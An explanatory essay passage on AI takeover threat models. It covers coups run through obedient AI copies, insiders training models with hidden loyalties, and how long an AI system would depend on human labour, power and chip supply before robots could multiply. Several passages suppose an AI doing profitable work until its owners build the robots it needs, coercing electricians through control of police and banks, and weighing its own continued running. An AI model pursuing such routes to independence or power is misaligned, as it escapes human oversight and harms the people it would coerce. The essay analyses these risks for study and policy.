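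A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Somebody inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve her while they appeared to serve their users. A few people could also keep exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Suppose a coup needs 20 units to obey, and each commander independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If copies of one AI model with the same 10% chance of refusing command the units, and all decide alike, the chance is 90%. The training of that one model would then matter as much as the consciences of thousands of officers. Identical decisions could also protect people, because if the developer had trained the model to refuse such orders reliably, every unit would refuse.

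In this scenario the AI doesn't need to want power, because a person with authority gives it permission to act. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit what AI systems may do offers little protection if the person who sets the limits is planning the coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to test models for hidden loyalties and several institutions to have access to the most capable systems.

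The argument is strongest for office work, surveillance and hacking, which software can do. Controlling a city whose inhabitants resist still takes soldiers, or many armed robots and people to repair them. A ruler could need far fewer supporters well before he could manage without any, and each remaining supporter would then have more bargaining power, as a palace guard does.

### Running industry without people

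Even a system that controlled a government would need electricity, working chips and repairs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours, and attributes 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the restarts without significant manual help, but it can't replace broken parts.

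Some of these needs become urgent sooner than others. A gas power station stops when its fuel runs out, which could be within hours or days. Chips last for years. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody made new ones, about 60% would still be working after ten years. A system without human help would therefore need control of fuel, power lines and repairs almost immediately, but it might have a decade or more to rebuild the chip industry.

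How long that would take depends on how fast robots could multiply. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. With existing physical technology, the robots and their factories could double about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might double much faster.

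Suppose an independent industry needs 100 million robots and the system starts with 100,000. The number of robots would have to double about ten times. The last column below assumes that 5% of the original chips fail each year.

| Time for robots to double | Time to reach 100 million | Original chips still working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 60% |
| 2 years | 20 years | 36% |
| 3 years | 30 years | 21% |

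The starting number and the target are only illustrative, but the table shows how much depends on the doubling time.

A yearly doubling would be far faster than normal economic growth, though output of some single products has grown that fast. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 95,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. But aircraft makers could use workers, metal and car factories that already existed. A self-sufficient robot industry would have to expand its own mines, power stations and chip plants at the same pace.

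If an economy's buildings and equipment are worth three times its annual output, and it spends all that output on making more of them, a rough calculation that ignores wear has them doubling in about 2.4 years. Robots don't sleep, so they could use much of the equipment for longer each day. If that doubled the output from the same equipment, the time would fall to about 1.4 years, which is still slower than doubling every year. Chip plants already run day and night, so longer hours would add little there.

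Chip plants also take years to build, and their most advanced machines depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. Robots need chips, so chip production could limit the speed of the whole expansion. Better designs might avoid this limit, for example by using simpler chips that older equipment can make. Davidson and Hadshar's figure seems possible for robots and ordinary factories, but much less certain for a complete industry that includes advanced chips.

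Davidson and Hadshar's first stage depends on human labour, which people might supply willingly because they would become richer. An AI system with the goal of becoming independent could do profitable work until its owners had built the robots it needed.

### Needing people for a time

None of the work in mines, power stations or chip plants is known to require a human body for ever. Robots may be clumsy today, but they can improve with practice, and one robot's skills can be copied to others as data. Dependence on human physical labour therefore looks temporary, though it could last from several years to several decades.

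Temporary dependence on human workers would not necessarily prevent an AI system from seizing power. Kings relied on farmers for food and still ruled them, because farmers who refused to work went hungry or faced soldiers, and they had difficulty all refusing together. A system that controlled the police and the banks could similarly pay or threaten electricians to keep them working. It would have little reason to leave them free, though it would need them alive. The electricians could still work slowly or sabotage equipment, and the system would be in real danger if enough of them did so at once.

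A system might instead be able to do enormous harm but unable to survive it. If it destroyed the power grid in a cyberattack, for instance, the system's own computers would soon stop. That would deter a system that planned ahead and cared about continuing to run, but not one that put some other goal first or wrongly believed it could manage alone.

AI systems may also stop depending on human help without any of them planning it. Mining and power companies have commercial reasons to replace staff with robots, and each replacement removes someone who could have refused to cooperate. A company could keep enough trained staff to run a power station by hand, but it would have to pay them every year while its competitors saved that money.
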